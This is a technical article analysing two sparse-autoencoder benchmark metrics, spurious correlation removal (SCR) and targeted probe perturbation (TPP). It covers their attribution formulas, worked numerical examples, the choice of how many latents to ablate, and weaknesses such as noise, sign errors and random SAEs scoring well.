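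Other researchers' probes differ just as much, even for the same professions and the same model. On Pythia-70M, the probe of Marks and colleagues decided 24.5% of conflicts by profession, compared with 45% for the probe in the table above. On Gemma-2-2B, the two teams' probes favour opposite cues. The accuracies reported for SHIFT give $c = 0.36$, against 0.72 in the 2024 paper. The layer is probably part of the reason, because Marks and colleagues chose theirs for its poor generalisation.

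In the audit, Chanin calls the batch size and the L1 penalty "load-bearing" for the score, and found on synthetic data that changing the batch size also changes how well SCR agrees with the true quality of an SAE. The documentation for SAE Bench, the suite's software package, says that the default settings reproduce the published results, and recommends using the same batch size for all the SAEs in a comparison. Keeping the defaults makes scores repeatable, but a batch size suited to Gemma-2-2B may not produce a useful mixture of cues on another model.

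### When profession becomes the cue to remove

The probes on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, as in SHIFT, so Karvonen and colleagues could remove gender and measure the rise in profession accuracy. Their probes on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. Profession accuracy was already 0.86 for professors and nurses, so removing gender could not have raised it much. The oracle that Marks and colleagues trained for the same pair, though perhaps at another layer, reached 0.95, which suggests a range of about nine points for telling good SAEs from bad ones.

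So the researchers reversed the test on Gemma, removing latents for profession and measuring how much better the probe became at predicting gender. The table below gives their best result with any SAE. "Kept" means the attribute they wanted the probe to use after the ablation. The last two columns give the share of conflicts that the probe decides by that attribute, calculated as before.

| Model and pair | Removed | Kept | Accuracy on kept, before | After | Conflicts decided by kept, before | After |
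|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor / nurse | gender | profession | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-70M, architect / journalist | gender | profession | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor / nurse | profession | gender | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect / journalist | profession | gender | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.89 |

A probe that no longer uses the removed attribute should be equally accurate whether the two attributes agree or conflict. Pythia comes close to this for professors and nurses, with an accuracy after ablation of 0.93 where the attributes agree and 0.89 where they conflict. On Gemma the corresponding figures are 0.98 and 0.68, so much of the information about profession remains. For architects and journalists on Gemma, the figures are much closer, at 0.99 and 0.89. Profession may be harder to remove than gender because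 a biography expresses it through a large and varied vocabulary, while pronouns and names carry most of the information about gender. These four results aren't enough to confirm that explanation, because the models and the SAEs also differ.

The reversal changes what "spurious" means. In SHIFT, gender is spurious only because nobody intended the classifier to use it. The ambiguous set doesn't make gender the wrong cue, since the examples labeled "professor" could equally be labeled "male". In the 2024 version of SCR, the spurious attribute on Gemma is the one the probe relies on more, and the intended attribute is the other one.

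Using the direction with more room for improvement is defensible as a test of whether an SAE keeps two concepts apart. If gender and profession have separate latents, one should be able to remove either and keep the other. This choice also makes differences between SAEs easier to see. But the score then has little to do with the problem that motivated SHIFT, because making a profession classifier better at guessing gender does not repair it. The choice also makes scores from different models hard to compare. A higher score on Pythia than on Gemma might mean that the Pythia SAE separates concepts better, or only that gender takes fewer latents to remove than profession does.

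It is also difficult to tell which attribute was removed to produce a given score in *SAEBench*. In Appendix D, Karvonen and colleagues name gender as the spurious attribute for the biographies and sentiment for the reviews. They also describe the test more loosely there, as removing latents for one attribute, "e.g., gender", to raise accuracy on the other, and use almost the same words in the web post that accompanied the release. They give no rule in either place for choosing which attribute to remove for a particular model or pair. The 2024 results on Gemma show that it is not safe to assume SCR always removes gender or sentiment, although that is the natural reading.

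The appendix also doesn't specify how the eight results are combined into one number. The 2024 paper averages over pairs, and *SAEBench* presumably does too. For one Gemma SAE with ten latents removed, Chanin reports a score of 0.208 on the four biography pairs and 0.287 on all eight. If the overall score is a plain average, the four review pairs must average about 0.37. An SAE's SCR score can therefore rise because of the Amazon reviews even if the SAE gets no better at separating gender from profession, the example that almost every description of the test uses.

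## Choosing the latents, removing them and computing the score

Once a biased probe exists, testing an SAE with SCR takes three steps: ranking the latents by how strongly they carry the spurious attribute, setting the top N to zero, and measuring how much the probe's accuracy on the intended label improves. Choices at each step affect the score, and published descriptions of SCR disagree about some of them.

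### Attribution scores

Marks and colleagues had to approximate each latent's effect because their latents were in many layers, with nonlinear computation between them and the classifier. SCR avoids this problem by using a single SAE at the layer the probe reads. Karvonen and colleagues give each latent $j$ an attribution score,

$$I_j = (d_j \cdot w)\,(\bar{z}_j^{+} - \bar{z}_j^{-})$$

where $d_j$ is the latent's decoder direction, $w$ is the probe's weight vector, and $\bar{z}_j^{+}$ and $\bar{z}_j^{-}$ are the latent's average activations on positive and negative examples. The left-hand factor is how far one unit of activation moves the probe's output. The right-hand factor is how much more the latent fires on one class than on the other.

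If a linear probe reads the SAE's output, this score is exact. Putting the SAE's reconstruction into the probe gives

$$w \cdot \hat{x} + b = (w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b) + \sum_j z_j\,(d_j \cdot w)$$

so setting $z_j$ to zero lowers the output for a text by exactly $z_j(d_j \cdot w)$. The average output for positive examples therefore falls by $\bar{z}_j^{+}(d_j \cdot w)$, the average for negative examples falls by $\bar{z}_j^{-}(d_j \cdot w)$, and the gap between the two averages shrinks by $I_j$. Removing several latents shrinks the gap by the sum of their scores. Averaging over the tokens of a text doesn't change any of this, because averaging is linear too. If the SAE and the probe are at different layers, the formula no longer holds, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest attribution patching instead.

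Take an invented SAE with three latents and a biased probe that labels a biography "nurse" when its output is positive.

| Latent fires on | $d_j \cdot w$ | Average on female nurses | Average on male professors | $I_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "she" and "her" | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| nursing terms | 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| full stops | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The full-stop latent adds 3 to every output, more than either of the others, but it doesn't help to separate the classes, so it scores zero. Karvonen and colleagues use the difference in averages to filter out latents like this one, which fire often on all kinds of text.

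The other two latents both get positive scores, so, as in SHIFT, something other than the ranking must determine which of them to remove.

### Letting a language model judge

In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues first used a method close to SHIFT. They ranked latents by the absolute value of their attribution to the biased probe and replaced the human reader with a judge, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each latent, the judge received the five passages that activated it most, out of 10,000 random web texts, and the five tokens that it most promotes in the output of the model being studied. The judge reasoned in writing, then rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the latent related to each concept on a list. A 4 means that most of the evidence clearly relates to the concept. A 1 means that none of the passages directly relates to it, though single tokens may have a distant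 connection.

The judge tended to give a 0 to latents that were related to a concept, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as a relation. This is a low threshold, and the scores in the prompt's worked examples are also generous. In one, a latent that fires on words about radio and television gets a 4 for "filmmaker".

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt after looking at the disagreements. They then measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. They got 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, both acceptable by their own standard of 0.4. If the judge and a person each call half of the latents related to a concept, these values mean they disagree on 28% of latents for gender and 21% for profession. If the researchers measured κ on the same 60 examples they used to revise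 the prompt, agreement on new latents is probably somewhat lower.

It is also unclear which latents the judge was supposed to pass for removal. In one part of the paper, Karvonen and colleagues keep latents that show any relation to a concept. In another, they keep only those that the judge considers unrelated to the desired concept. The two rules give opposite results for a latent that fires on brackets, because such a latent is unrelated to both profession and gender. Only the second rule resembles SHIFT, in which the person needs to know what the classifier is for but not which cue has misled it.

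The judge's errors also have different effects under the two rules. If the rule is to remove latents unrelated to profession, failing to recognise a nursing latent means removing it, which damages the classifier. If the rule is to remove latents related to gender, failing to recognise a latent for "she" only leaves some of the gender cue in place.

### Ranking by the spurious label

The alternative in the 2024 paper uses another probe, trained to predict the spurious attribute itself, and removes the latents with the largest absolute attribution to that probe. This method needs no judge, and Karvonen and colleagues adopted it for *SAEBench*.

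In the three-latent example, suppose the "she" latent's direction has a dot product of 0.6 with the gender probe's weights. On a balanced set, the latent averages 4 for women and 0 for men, so it scores 2.4. The nursing latent averages 2.5 for both women and men, because half of each group are nurses, so it scores 0. The ranking now separates the two latents without anyone inspecting them.

This convenience requires data that SHIFT was designed to work without. In the ambiguous set, gender and profession give every biography the same label, so a gender probe trained on it would be the same as the biased probe. The gender probe must therefore be trained on biographies that include male nurses and female professors. Karvonen and colleagues note in a footnote that this way of choosing latents matches the "feature skyline" in SHIFT, a comparison that used the balanced set. The *SAEBench* score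 therefore automates that comparison and leaves out the human judgement that SHIFT was meant to test.

In the web post on the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues give three reasons for dropping the judge: its cost, its possible biases, and the strong correlation between scores with and without it (0.81 in the 2024 paper). They also found that most latents chosen with the spurious label were interpretable according to the judge, particularly in SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 100.

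A correlation of 0.81 means that one version of the score accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the other ($0.81^2 \approx 0.66$). That is reassuring when SAEs differ greatly, as they did in the 2024 paper, but the remaining third could easily change the order of two similar SAEs. The two versions are also the scores before and after applying the judge's filter, so if most latents pass the filter, both versions remove largely the same latents and should correlate whether or not the judge is any good.

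The main drawback is that SCR now tests only whether two concepts are separable, not whether a person could find the cue. An SAE that represents gender with five separate but unreadable latents can score as well as one with five latents that people could recognise as words such as "she" and "husband". A commenter on *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* points out that SHIFT can expose a spurious correlation that nobody had noticed, which is impossible if the latents are chosen using labels for that correlation.

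The attribution score ranks latents by their effect on the gender probe, but the final result depends on their effect on the biased probe, which may have picked up gender along a slightly different direction. Ranking by absolute value adds to this small mismatch. A latent that fires more on women but pushes the probe towards "male" gets a negative score, and removing it widens the gender gap. The ranking treats it the same as a latent whose removal narrows the gap.

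In the audit, Chanin describes the selection differently, saying that SCR picks the latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the spurious attribute. That difference is only the right-hand factor of the attribution score. Suppose a latent averages 20 on women's biographies and 14 on men's, but its direction has a dot product of only 0.05 with the gender probe's weights. This latent ranks above the "she" latent by difference in activation (6 versus 4) but below it by attribution (0.3 versus 2.4).

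The benchmark's designers describe attribution in both *SAEBench* and the web post, so their account is more likely to be correct. The disagreement does not cast doubt on the audit's numbers, because Chanin ran the benchmark's own software and closely reproduced a published result. His average score for a Gemma Scope SAE with ten latents removed was 0.287, compared with 0.284 in the public results.

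### Setting latents to zero

After choosing a set $S$ of latents, one sets them to zero and applies the biased probe again without retraining it. The probe's input can be either the SAE's output without the chosen latents, $\hat{x} - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j$, or that output with the reconstruction error added back, $x - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j$.

The 2024 paper describes a probe that reads the SAE's output directly. In an appendix to *SAEBench*, however, Karvonen and colleagues write that for SCR and TPP they typically compute the error, change the latents and then add the error back, as SHIFT does. The aim is to make sure that only the chosen latents change. (They leave the error out of RAVEL, another evaluation in the suite, because including it lowered the scores there.)

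The difference matters when part of the cue is in the error. Suppose gender adds 2 or −2 to the probe's output and profession adds 1 or −1. If the latents supply 1.5 of the 2 from gender and the error supplies 0.5, removing all the gender latents leaves 0.5 from gender against 1 from profession, so profession determines every answer. If the error instead supplies 1.2 of the 2, gender still outweighs profession after the ablation, and the probe's accuracy on profession does not improve. With the error added back, an SAE scores lower if its latents fail to capture gender, which seems fair in a test of how completely they represent it.

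If the probe reads only the SAE's output, an SAE that fails to capture gender can look successful. If the SAE reconstructs profession but leaves gender entirely in the error, the probe's input contains no gender information even before any latents are removed. The SAE's score then depends on whether the accuracy before ablation was measured on the original activations or on the reconstruction.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* explains that the circuit analysis behind SHIFT treats the SAE's error as a separate node alongside the latents. For a linear probe, the error contributes $w \cdot (\bar{\varepsilon}^{+} - \bar{\varepsilon}^{-})$ to the gap between two classes, where $\bar{\varepsilon}^{+}$ and $\bar{\varepsilon}^{-}$ are the average errors over the positive and negative examples. Researchers could report this number next to the score, which would show whether a poor result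 came from a cue spread across many latents or from one that the SAE had missed.

Zero also isn't a neutral value for a latent, which can spoil the result even when the SAE is perfect. In the three-latent example, an offset of −4.5 puts the threshold halfway between the two groups in the ambiguous set. The outputs are then:

| Biography | Before | "She" latent set to 0 | "She" latent set to its average, 2 |
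|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Male nurse | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Female professor | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Male professor | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Before the ablation, the probe follows gender and gets half of the professions right. Setting the latent to zero completely removes the effect of gender, and the outputs separate nurses from professors. But every output is negative, so the probe classifies everyone as a professor and still gets half of them right. Setting the latent to its average on the ambiguous set removes the effect of gender just as completely and gives the right profession every time.

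In practice the shift may be smaller, because an SAE is likely to have latents for "he" as well, and removing the two kinds moves the threshold in opposite directions. But the score still partly depends on whether the effects of removing the chosen latents happen to balance. This problem probably affected SHIFT on Gemma before retraining.

Zeroing is nonetheless a stricter test than steering. Suppose an SAE spreads gender evenly over 20 latents that each contribute 0.1 to the probe's output, for a total of 2. Zeroing five of them leaves 1.5. Steering the same five to −3 times their usual activation brings the total to zero, so gender appears to be removed even though 15 of its latents are unchanged. The unlearning evaluation in *SAEBench*, which is meant to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, uses steering. It sets 10 or 20 latents to negative values with multipliers from 25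 to 200.

The decoder directions matter too. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired on the same texts as before but wrote another latent's direction. With ten latents removed, the SCR score on the biographies fell from 0.208 to −0.002. Scores on sparse probing, a test that trains small classifiers on the latents' activations, hardly changed. SCR therefore detects a kind of damage that a test based only on activations misses. (This result does not reveal which selection rule the software uses. Choosing latents by activation alone would remove the wrong directions, and choosing them by attribution would produce positive and negative effects that largely cancel.)

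### From accuracies to a score

Karvonen and colleagues define the score as the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

All three accuracies are for the intended label on the balanced set. $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the biased probe, $A_{\text{abl}}$ that of the same probe after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ that of a probe trained directly on the intended label. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 means that the ablated probe is as accurate as the oracle. The score is negative if the ablation lowers the probe's accuracy.

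The accuracies reported for SHIFT give a score of $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$ on Pythia and $(76.0 - 67.7)/(95.0 - 67.7) = 0.30$ on Gemma without retraining. The neuron skyline on Gemma scores about −0.10 because removing neurons lowered the accuracy from 67.7% to 65.1%.

The score alone doesn't show why it is low. The table below splits accuracy on profession into $a$, for biographies where gender and profession imply the same answer, and $c$, for those where they conflict.

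| Classifier | Score | $a$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, biased | 0 | 0.993 | 0.245 |
| Pythia, neuron skyline | 0.44 | 0.987 | 0.523 |
| Pythia, SHIFT | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.845 |
| Pythia, oracle | 1 | 0.924 | 0.936 |
| Gemma, biased | 0 | 0.996 | 0.358 |
| Gemma, neuron skyline | −0.10 | 0.994 | 0.308 |
| Gemma, SHIFT | 0.30 | 0.775 | 0.745 |
| Gemma, feature skyline | 0.48 | 0.845 | 0.771 |
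| Gemma, oracle | 1 | 0.956 | 0.944 |

The difference between $a$ and $c$ shows how much of the cue remains, and so how complete the chosen set of latents was. If the difference is small but both values are well below the oracle's, the ablation has also damaged the classifier's use of profession. This suggests poor isolation, although a misplaced threshold produces the same pattern.

For SHIFT on Gemma, the difference between $a$ and $c$ is only 0.03, so leftover gender cannot explain the low score. Accuracy on profession is the average of $a$ and $c$, so the rise in $c$ from 0.358 to 0.745 adds 0.71 to the score and the fall in $a$ from 0.996 to 0.775 subtracts 0.40. Some of that fall is inevitable, because a classifier without gender loses a cue that helped it whenever gender and profession agreed. Even the oracle's $a$ is only 0.956, which accounts for 0.04 of the fall. The remaining 0.18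 is damage or a misplaced threshold. On Pythia, $a$ after SHIFT matches the oracle's, so there is no such loss.

An SAE that left much of the gender cue in place could also have scored 0.30. If $a$ had stayed at 0.996 and $c$ had risen only to 0.524, accuracy on profession would still have been 76.0%. The evaluation can distinguish the two cases by using the same predictions to compute the probe's accuracy on gender after the ablation, which is 51.5% in the actual case and would be 73.6% in the hypothetical one.

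Karvonen and colleagues write in *SAEBench* that dividing by the possible improvement allows fair comparison across classes and models. The division corrects for some probes starting closer to the oracle than others, but not for some cues being harder to remove. A score of 1 may also be out of reach for some probes, since SCR never retrains them.

Division also magnifies noise when the denominator is small. If the biased probe is 31 points below the oracle, as on Pythia, an error of one point in the accuracy after ablation changes the score by about 0.03. If it is only five points below, the same error changes the score by 0.20. One point is a realistic amount, because the benchmark tests on 1,000 texts, and an accuracy near 90% then has a standard error of about 0.9 points. (The errors before and after ablation partly cancel, since the texts are the same.)

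Requiring probes to reach 60% on both attributes does not prevent this, because a probe with 60% on gender can have up to 90% on profession, which may be very close to the oracle.

A single pair with a small gap can cause most of the noise in the average score. If eight pairs each have a gap of 30 points and an independent error of one point, the error in the average is about 0.012. If one of those gaps is five points instead, the error rises to about 0.027. Weighting pairs by gap size or leaving out pairs with a gap below some minimum would reduce the problem.

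### How many latents to remove

The score also depends on N, the number of latents removed. Nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should use for gender, and Karvonen and colleagues call the choice of N an open problem. In the 2024 paper, they increased N until the SAEs differed significantly in performance, found that larger models needed a larger N, and used 50 for their main results on Gemma. Choosing N this way makes the test more sensitive, but the differences it finds may not be differences in quality.

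For *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues remove 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents in turn and present the results for 20, on the grounds that a person could inspect that many by hand. They report that differences between SAE designs are similar from 5 to 50 but that the pattern breaks down at 500. In the audit, Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting. He also gives scores across the whole range for four public SAEs, averaged over five runs with different random seeds:

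| SAE | N = 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, about 16,000 latents | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.287 | 0.363 | **0.410** | 0.347 | 0.302 |
| Gemma-2-2B, about 65,000 latents | 0.048 | 0.114 | 0.174 | 0.263 | 0.349 | **0.364** | 0.351 |
| GPT-2 Small, about 32,000 latents | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.128 | 0.181 | 0.231 | **0.250** | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 latents | 0.045 | 0.079 | 0.121 | 0.163 | 0.182 | 0.227 | **0.241** |

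The scores rise at first because removing more latents removes more of the cue. For three of the SAEs, the scores eventually fall, presumably because the latents further down the ranking carry more information about the intended attribute than about the spurious one. The best N is 50 for one SAE, 100 for two and 500 for the fourth.

No single N suits every SAE. Suppose one SAE represents gender with five latents and another with 40. Removing ten latents takes out five unrelated ones from the first SAE and leaves 30 gender latents in the second. Removing 40 takes out all the gender latents in the second but also 35 unrelated latents in the first. A small N mostly favors SAEs that concentrate a concept in a few latents. As N grows, the score depends more on whether removing the lower-ranked latents is harmless, and the procedure gets much further from anything a person would do by hand. The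 smaller Gemma SAE has about 125 latents active on an average token, so removing 500 removes four times as many as are normally active at once.

Which of the two Gemma SAEs scores higher depends on N, the number of latents removed. At N = 10, the smaller SAE scores 0.287 and the larger 0.174, a wide gap given that neither score varied by more than about 0.01 between runs. At N = 100, the scores are too close to separate. At N = 500, the larger SAE scores 0.351 and the smaller 0.302, but the standard deviations between runs are 0.022 and 0.037 respectively, so a single run of each could easily show the opposite order.

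Choosing the best N separately for each SAE would help SAEs that spread a concept over more latents, but the score would no longer measure how compactly an SAE represents a concept. Reporting the whole curve of scores against N avoids the choice, though it may not identify a single best SAE. An SCR score should at least be reported with its N, because the choice can change the result substantially. For the larger Gemma SAE, increasing N from Chanin's standard setting of 10 to the 20 used in *SAEBench* raises the score from 0.174 to 0.263.

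## Targeted Probe Perturbation, a version without correlated labels

SCR's eight class pairs come from only two datasets, and adding more is hard. Each text needs a label for the intended attribute and another for the spurious one, but most text classification datasets have only one kind of label. All four combinations of the attributes must also be common enough to fill a balanced set. Chanin had trouble meeting this second requirement even with synthetic data, where he knew every feature. He required at least 100 examples of each combination in a pool of 60,000 activations, and no pair involving the rarer features qualified because the two features hardly ever occurred together.

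Karvonen and colleagues introduced Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) in the 2024 paper to avoid these requirements. It works with any dataset that assigns each text to exactly one of several classes. TPP tests whether removing one class's latents harms only that class's probe, rather than whether a biased classifier improves.

### The procedure

TPP has four steps:

1. Train a separate probe for each class, using texts from that class and a random mix of the others. The dentist probe, for example, learns to answer "dentist or not".
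2. Rank the latents by their attribution score for each class's probe and take the top N.
3. Set one class's N latents to zero and run all the probes again without retraining them.
4. Compare the accuracy lost by that class's probe with the accuracy lost by the others, and repeat for every class.

*SAEBench* uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon product categories (toys and games, cell phones and accessories, industrial and scientific, musical instruments, and electronics). TPP has the same probe settings as SCR but is faster, taking about five minutes for setup and two minutes per SAE.

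Unlike SCR, TPP keeps the sign of the attribution score, because Karvonen and colleagues want only latents that actively contribute to the target class.

The sign does not quite guarantee this. Suppose a latent for legal terms has a dot product of −0.2 with the dentist probe's weights, and its average activation is 0 on dentists and 2 on everyone else. Its score is $(-0.2)(0 - 2) = 0.4$, which is positive because the probe uses legal terms as evidence that someone is not a dentist. Removing this latent would harm the attorney probe, even if the SAE separates the two professions perfectly. An implementation can avoid this by considering only latents that fire more on the target class, but the published formula does not require it.

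### The formula and its sign

Let $\Delta_{i,j}$ be the change in accuracy of the probe for class $j$ after removing the latents chosen for class $i$. The definition in the 2024 paper amounts to

$$\max_{i} \Delta_{i,i} \;-\; \max_{i \neq j} \Delta_{i,j}$$

The researchers cannot have intended this. If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy, the change is negative, so a good SAE gets a negative score. The maxima also select the probes whose accuracy fell least.

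Karvonen and colleagues replaced the maxima with means in the web post of December 2024, and *SAEBench* has the same version. The sign is still reversed in both. *SAEBench*'s published results use positive numbers for losses of accuracy, which gives

$$D_{i,j} = -\Delta_{i,j}, \qquad S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j} D_{i,j} \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j} D_{i,j}$$

A higher score is therefore better. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists the three numbers the software reports: the intended drop (the left-hand mean), the unintended drop (the right-hand mean) and the total, which is their difference. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also notes that practitioners report a positive score, but attributes this to normalization. The results files show a change of sign but no normalization.

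### An example with four professions

The table below gives invented results for two SAEs. Each number is the drop in a probe's accuracy, in percentage points, when the latents for the profession on the left are set to zero.

| SAE | Latents removed | Accountant probe | Attorney probe | Dentist probe | Filmmaker probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | accountant | **30** | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Separated | attorney | 3 | **28** | 0 | 1 |
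| Separated | dentist | 1 | 1 | **36** | 0 |
| Separated | filmmaker | 0 | 1 | 1 | **34** |
| Mixed | accountant | **30** | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Mixed | attorney | 26 | **28** | 4 | 2 |
| Mixed | dentist | 5 | 4 | **36** | 1 |
| Mixed | filmmaker | 3 | 5 | 4 | **34** |

The intended drop is the average of the four bold numbers, which is 32 points for both SAEs. The other 12 numbers average 1 point for the separated SAE and 7 for the mixed one. Their TPP scores are therefore $0.32 - 0.01 = 0.31$ and $0.32 - 0.07 = 0.25$.

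The mixed SAE barely separates accountants from attorneys, perhaps because it uses the same latents for firms and clients in both professions. This lowers its score only a little, because the metric averages the two bad results with ten better ones. Taking the maxima of the drops instead would penalize the same fault much more, giving $0.36 - 0.03 = 0.33$ for the other SAE and $0.36 - 0.26 = 0.10$ for the mixed one. The formula as printed in 2024 gives −0.28 and −0.27, so the mixed SAE scores slightly higher.

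### Results for a real SAE

A results file on Hugging Face gives the intended and unintended drops for a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B. Each figure is an average over five classes.

| N | Biographies: intended | Unintended | Score | Reviews: intended | Unintended | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.027 | 0.152 | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.340 | 0.079 | 0.261 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.073 |
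| 10 | 0.404 | 0.130 | **0.274** | 0.145 | 0.016 | 0.129 |
| 20 | 0.441 | 0.193 | 0.247 | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.189 |
| 50 | 0.460 | 0.272 | 0.188 | 0.348 | 0.034 | 0.315 |
| 100 | 0.462 | 0.312 | 0.150 | 0.410 | 0.040 | 0.371 |
| 500 | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.090 | 0.431 | 0.057 | **0.374** |

The intended drop in accuracy levels off below 0.5. This is expected if half of each probe's test texts belong to its class, because a probe that classifies every text as negative still has 50% accuracy. A probe that starts at 95% can lose only 45 points this way. TPP scores therefore have a practical ceiling of about 0.5 and cannot be compared directly with SCR scores, which reach 1 when the ablated probe matches the oracle.

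On the biographies, the intended drop is close to this limit by N = 20, so removing more latents mostly damages the other probes, and the best N is 10. On the reviews, the intended drop keeps growing with N while the other probes are barely affected, and the best N is 500. The overall score doesn't show this difference because it averages the two datasets. It is 0.218 at N = 20 and rises only to 0.260 at N = 100.

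*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) points out that TPP takes the difference between two drops, not their ratio, and so favors whichever method changes the activations more. In the biographies, for example, removing two latents harms the intended probe 6.6 times as much as the others, while removing 50 harms it only 1.7 times as much. Yet removing 50 gives the higher score, 0.188 against 0.152. One could correct for this by comparing SAEs at the same drop on the intended probe, removing as many latents from each as it needs to reach that drop. The software already reports the necessary numbers.

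A large intended drop also doesn't prove that the chosen latents capture the whole concept. Suppose the dentist probe's output is 3 for every dentist and −3 for everyone else, with the threshold at zero. If removing some latents lowers the dentists' outputs by 4 and leaves the others unchanged, the outputs become −1 and −3. The probe now classifies everyone as a non-dentist, and its accuracy falls to 50%, as low as if the concept were gone. But a third of the original gap remains, and a retrained probe could still identify every dentist. TPP therefore tests completeness less strictly than the argument for zero-ablation suggests, because under these conditions removing slightly more than half of the gap is enough to break the probe.

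### What TPP found in 2024 and 2025

In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues removed up to 50 latents per class from SAEs trained on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored clearly higher than Standard SAEs, the paper's name for the basic ReLU design. The comparison with TopK is cleaner because the researchers trained the TopK and Standard SAEs themselves on the same amount of text, but took the JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope.

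On average, scores rose during training. TopK SAEs reached 80% of their final score by 10% of training, and Standard SAEs by 31%. The researchers saved checkpoints only at 0%, 1%, 10%, 31% and 100% of training, so the Standard SAEs could have reached that level at any point between 10% and 31%.

They also used the language-model judge from their SCR experiments to filter out latents unrelated to the class. Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for SCR. By that measure the judge adds little, and without it TPP takes little enough compute to run repeatedly while an SAE trains.

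In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on TPP at L0 values between 20 and 200, and that ReLU SAEs did worst. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, scores fell as width increased from about 16,000 latents to a million.

Unexpectedly, TPP favored SAEs with an L0 above 400, well above the range of 20 to 200 where researchers usually find the most interpretable latents. SCR did not favor such dense SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs have to combine several concepts in each active latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate. That is plausible, but it should also lower the SCR scores of sparse SAEs. Alternatively, removing 20 latents may change the activations more in a dense SAE, where each latent fires on more of the text, and TPP may give the larger change a higher score. The reported scores do not show which explanation is right.

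### A random SAE that scored well

An appendix to the 2024 paper gives a stronger reason to be suspicious of dense SAEs. Without the judge, an untrained Standard SAE with random weights did fairly well on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to its density. About 9,000 of its 18,432 latents were active at once, although the activations have only 2,304 dimensions. This is unsurprising, because a ReLU latent with random weights fires about half of the time.

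These latents have learned nothing and only provide a large number of directions, but TPP can still separate the classes because it uses the class labels to choose among them. For example, the 50 out of 18,432 random decoder directions that best match the dentist probe's weights each match them very weakly, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.06, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Their sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.4, because their components along the probe's weights add up while the rest largely cancel. If all 50 are active to a similar degree, zeroing them removes a direction that is fairly specific to dentists.

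The judge guards against this because random latents have no recognisable meaning. Karvonen and colleagues report that scores with and without the judge converge once training has made the Standard SAE sparser. The correlation of 0.88 is therefore not a good reason to always drop the judge, which matters most for unusual SAEs like this one.

A result from Chanin's audit fits the density explanation. He built a random SAE with the same L0 as a trained Gemma Scope SAE, about 125. With ten latents removed, the random SAE scored 0.002 on TPP and the trained one scored 0.046. This is only modest support, because the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs. Chanin rejects TPP partly because of such noise and partly because its scores are only weakly linked to true quality. The 2024 test also removed more latents, up to 50, which gives a random SAE more directions to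 combine.

*SAEBench* includes a related experiment with a random language model instead of a random SAE. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a normal copy of Pythia-1B and on a copy with its initial random weights. SAEs from the normal model did better on most measures, including SCR, but those from the random model did better on TPP. The researchers warn against reading this as a failure of TPP, because probes on the random model start from much lower accuracy, so the two models' scores are hard to compare.

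That is a fair warning, but lower starting accuracy cannot explain the higher score by itself, because having less accuracy to lose should lower the score. Perhaps the random model's probes give outputs closer to the threshold, so a small change reverses more of their answers. If so, a high TPP score can come from probes whose answers are easily reversed as well as from well-separated concepts.

### What TPP gains and gives up

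TPP directly measures side effects on several related concepts, while SCR compares one intended attribute with one spurious attribute. SCR also combines removal and damage in a single accuracy. TPP reports them separately, so readers can tell whether an SAE scored badly because its latents had little effect or because they affected every class. TPP also doesn't require training a probe that relies on the right mixture of two cues, which is a delicate step in SCR.

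TPP, like SCR, depends on what the language model can represent, so Karvonen and colleagues left the Amazon reviews out of both for Pythia-70M.

TPP's main disadvantage is that it has no biased classifier to repair. SHIFT showed that removing latents could make a classifier better at its intended task, and SCR keeps a version of that goal. In TPP, every probe already works at the start, and a high score shows only that one can selectively damage a probe, which is further from anything a user would want to do.

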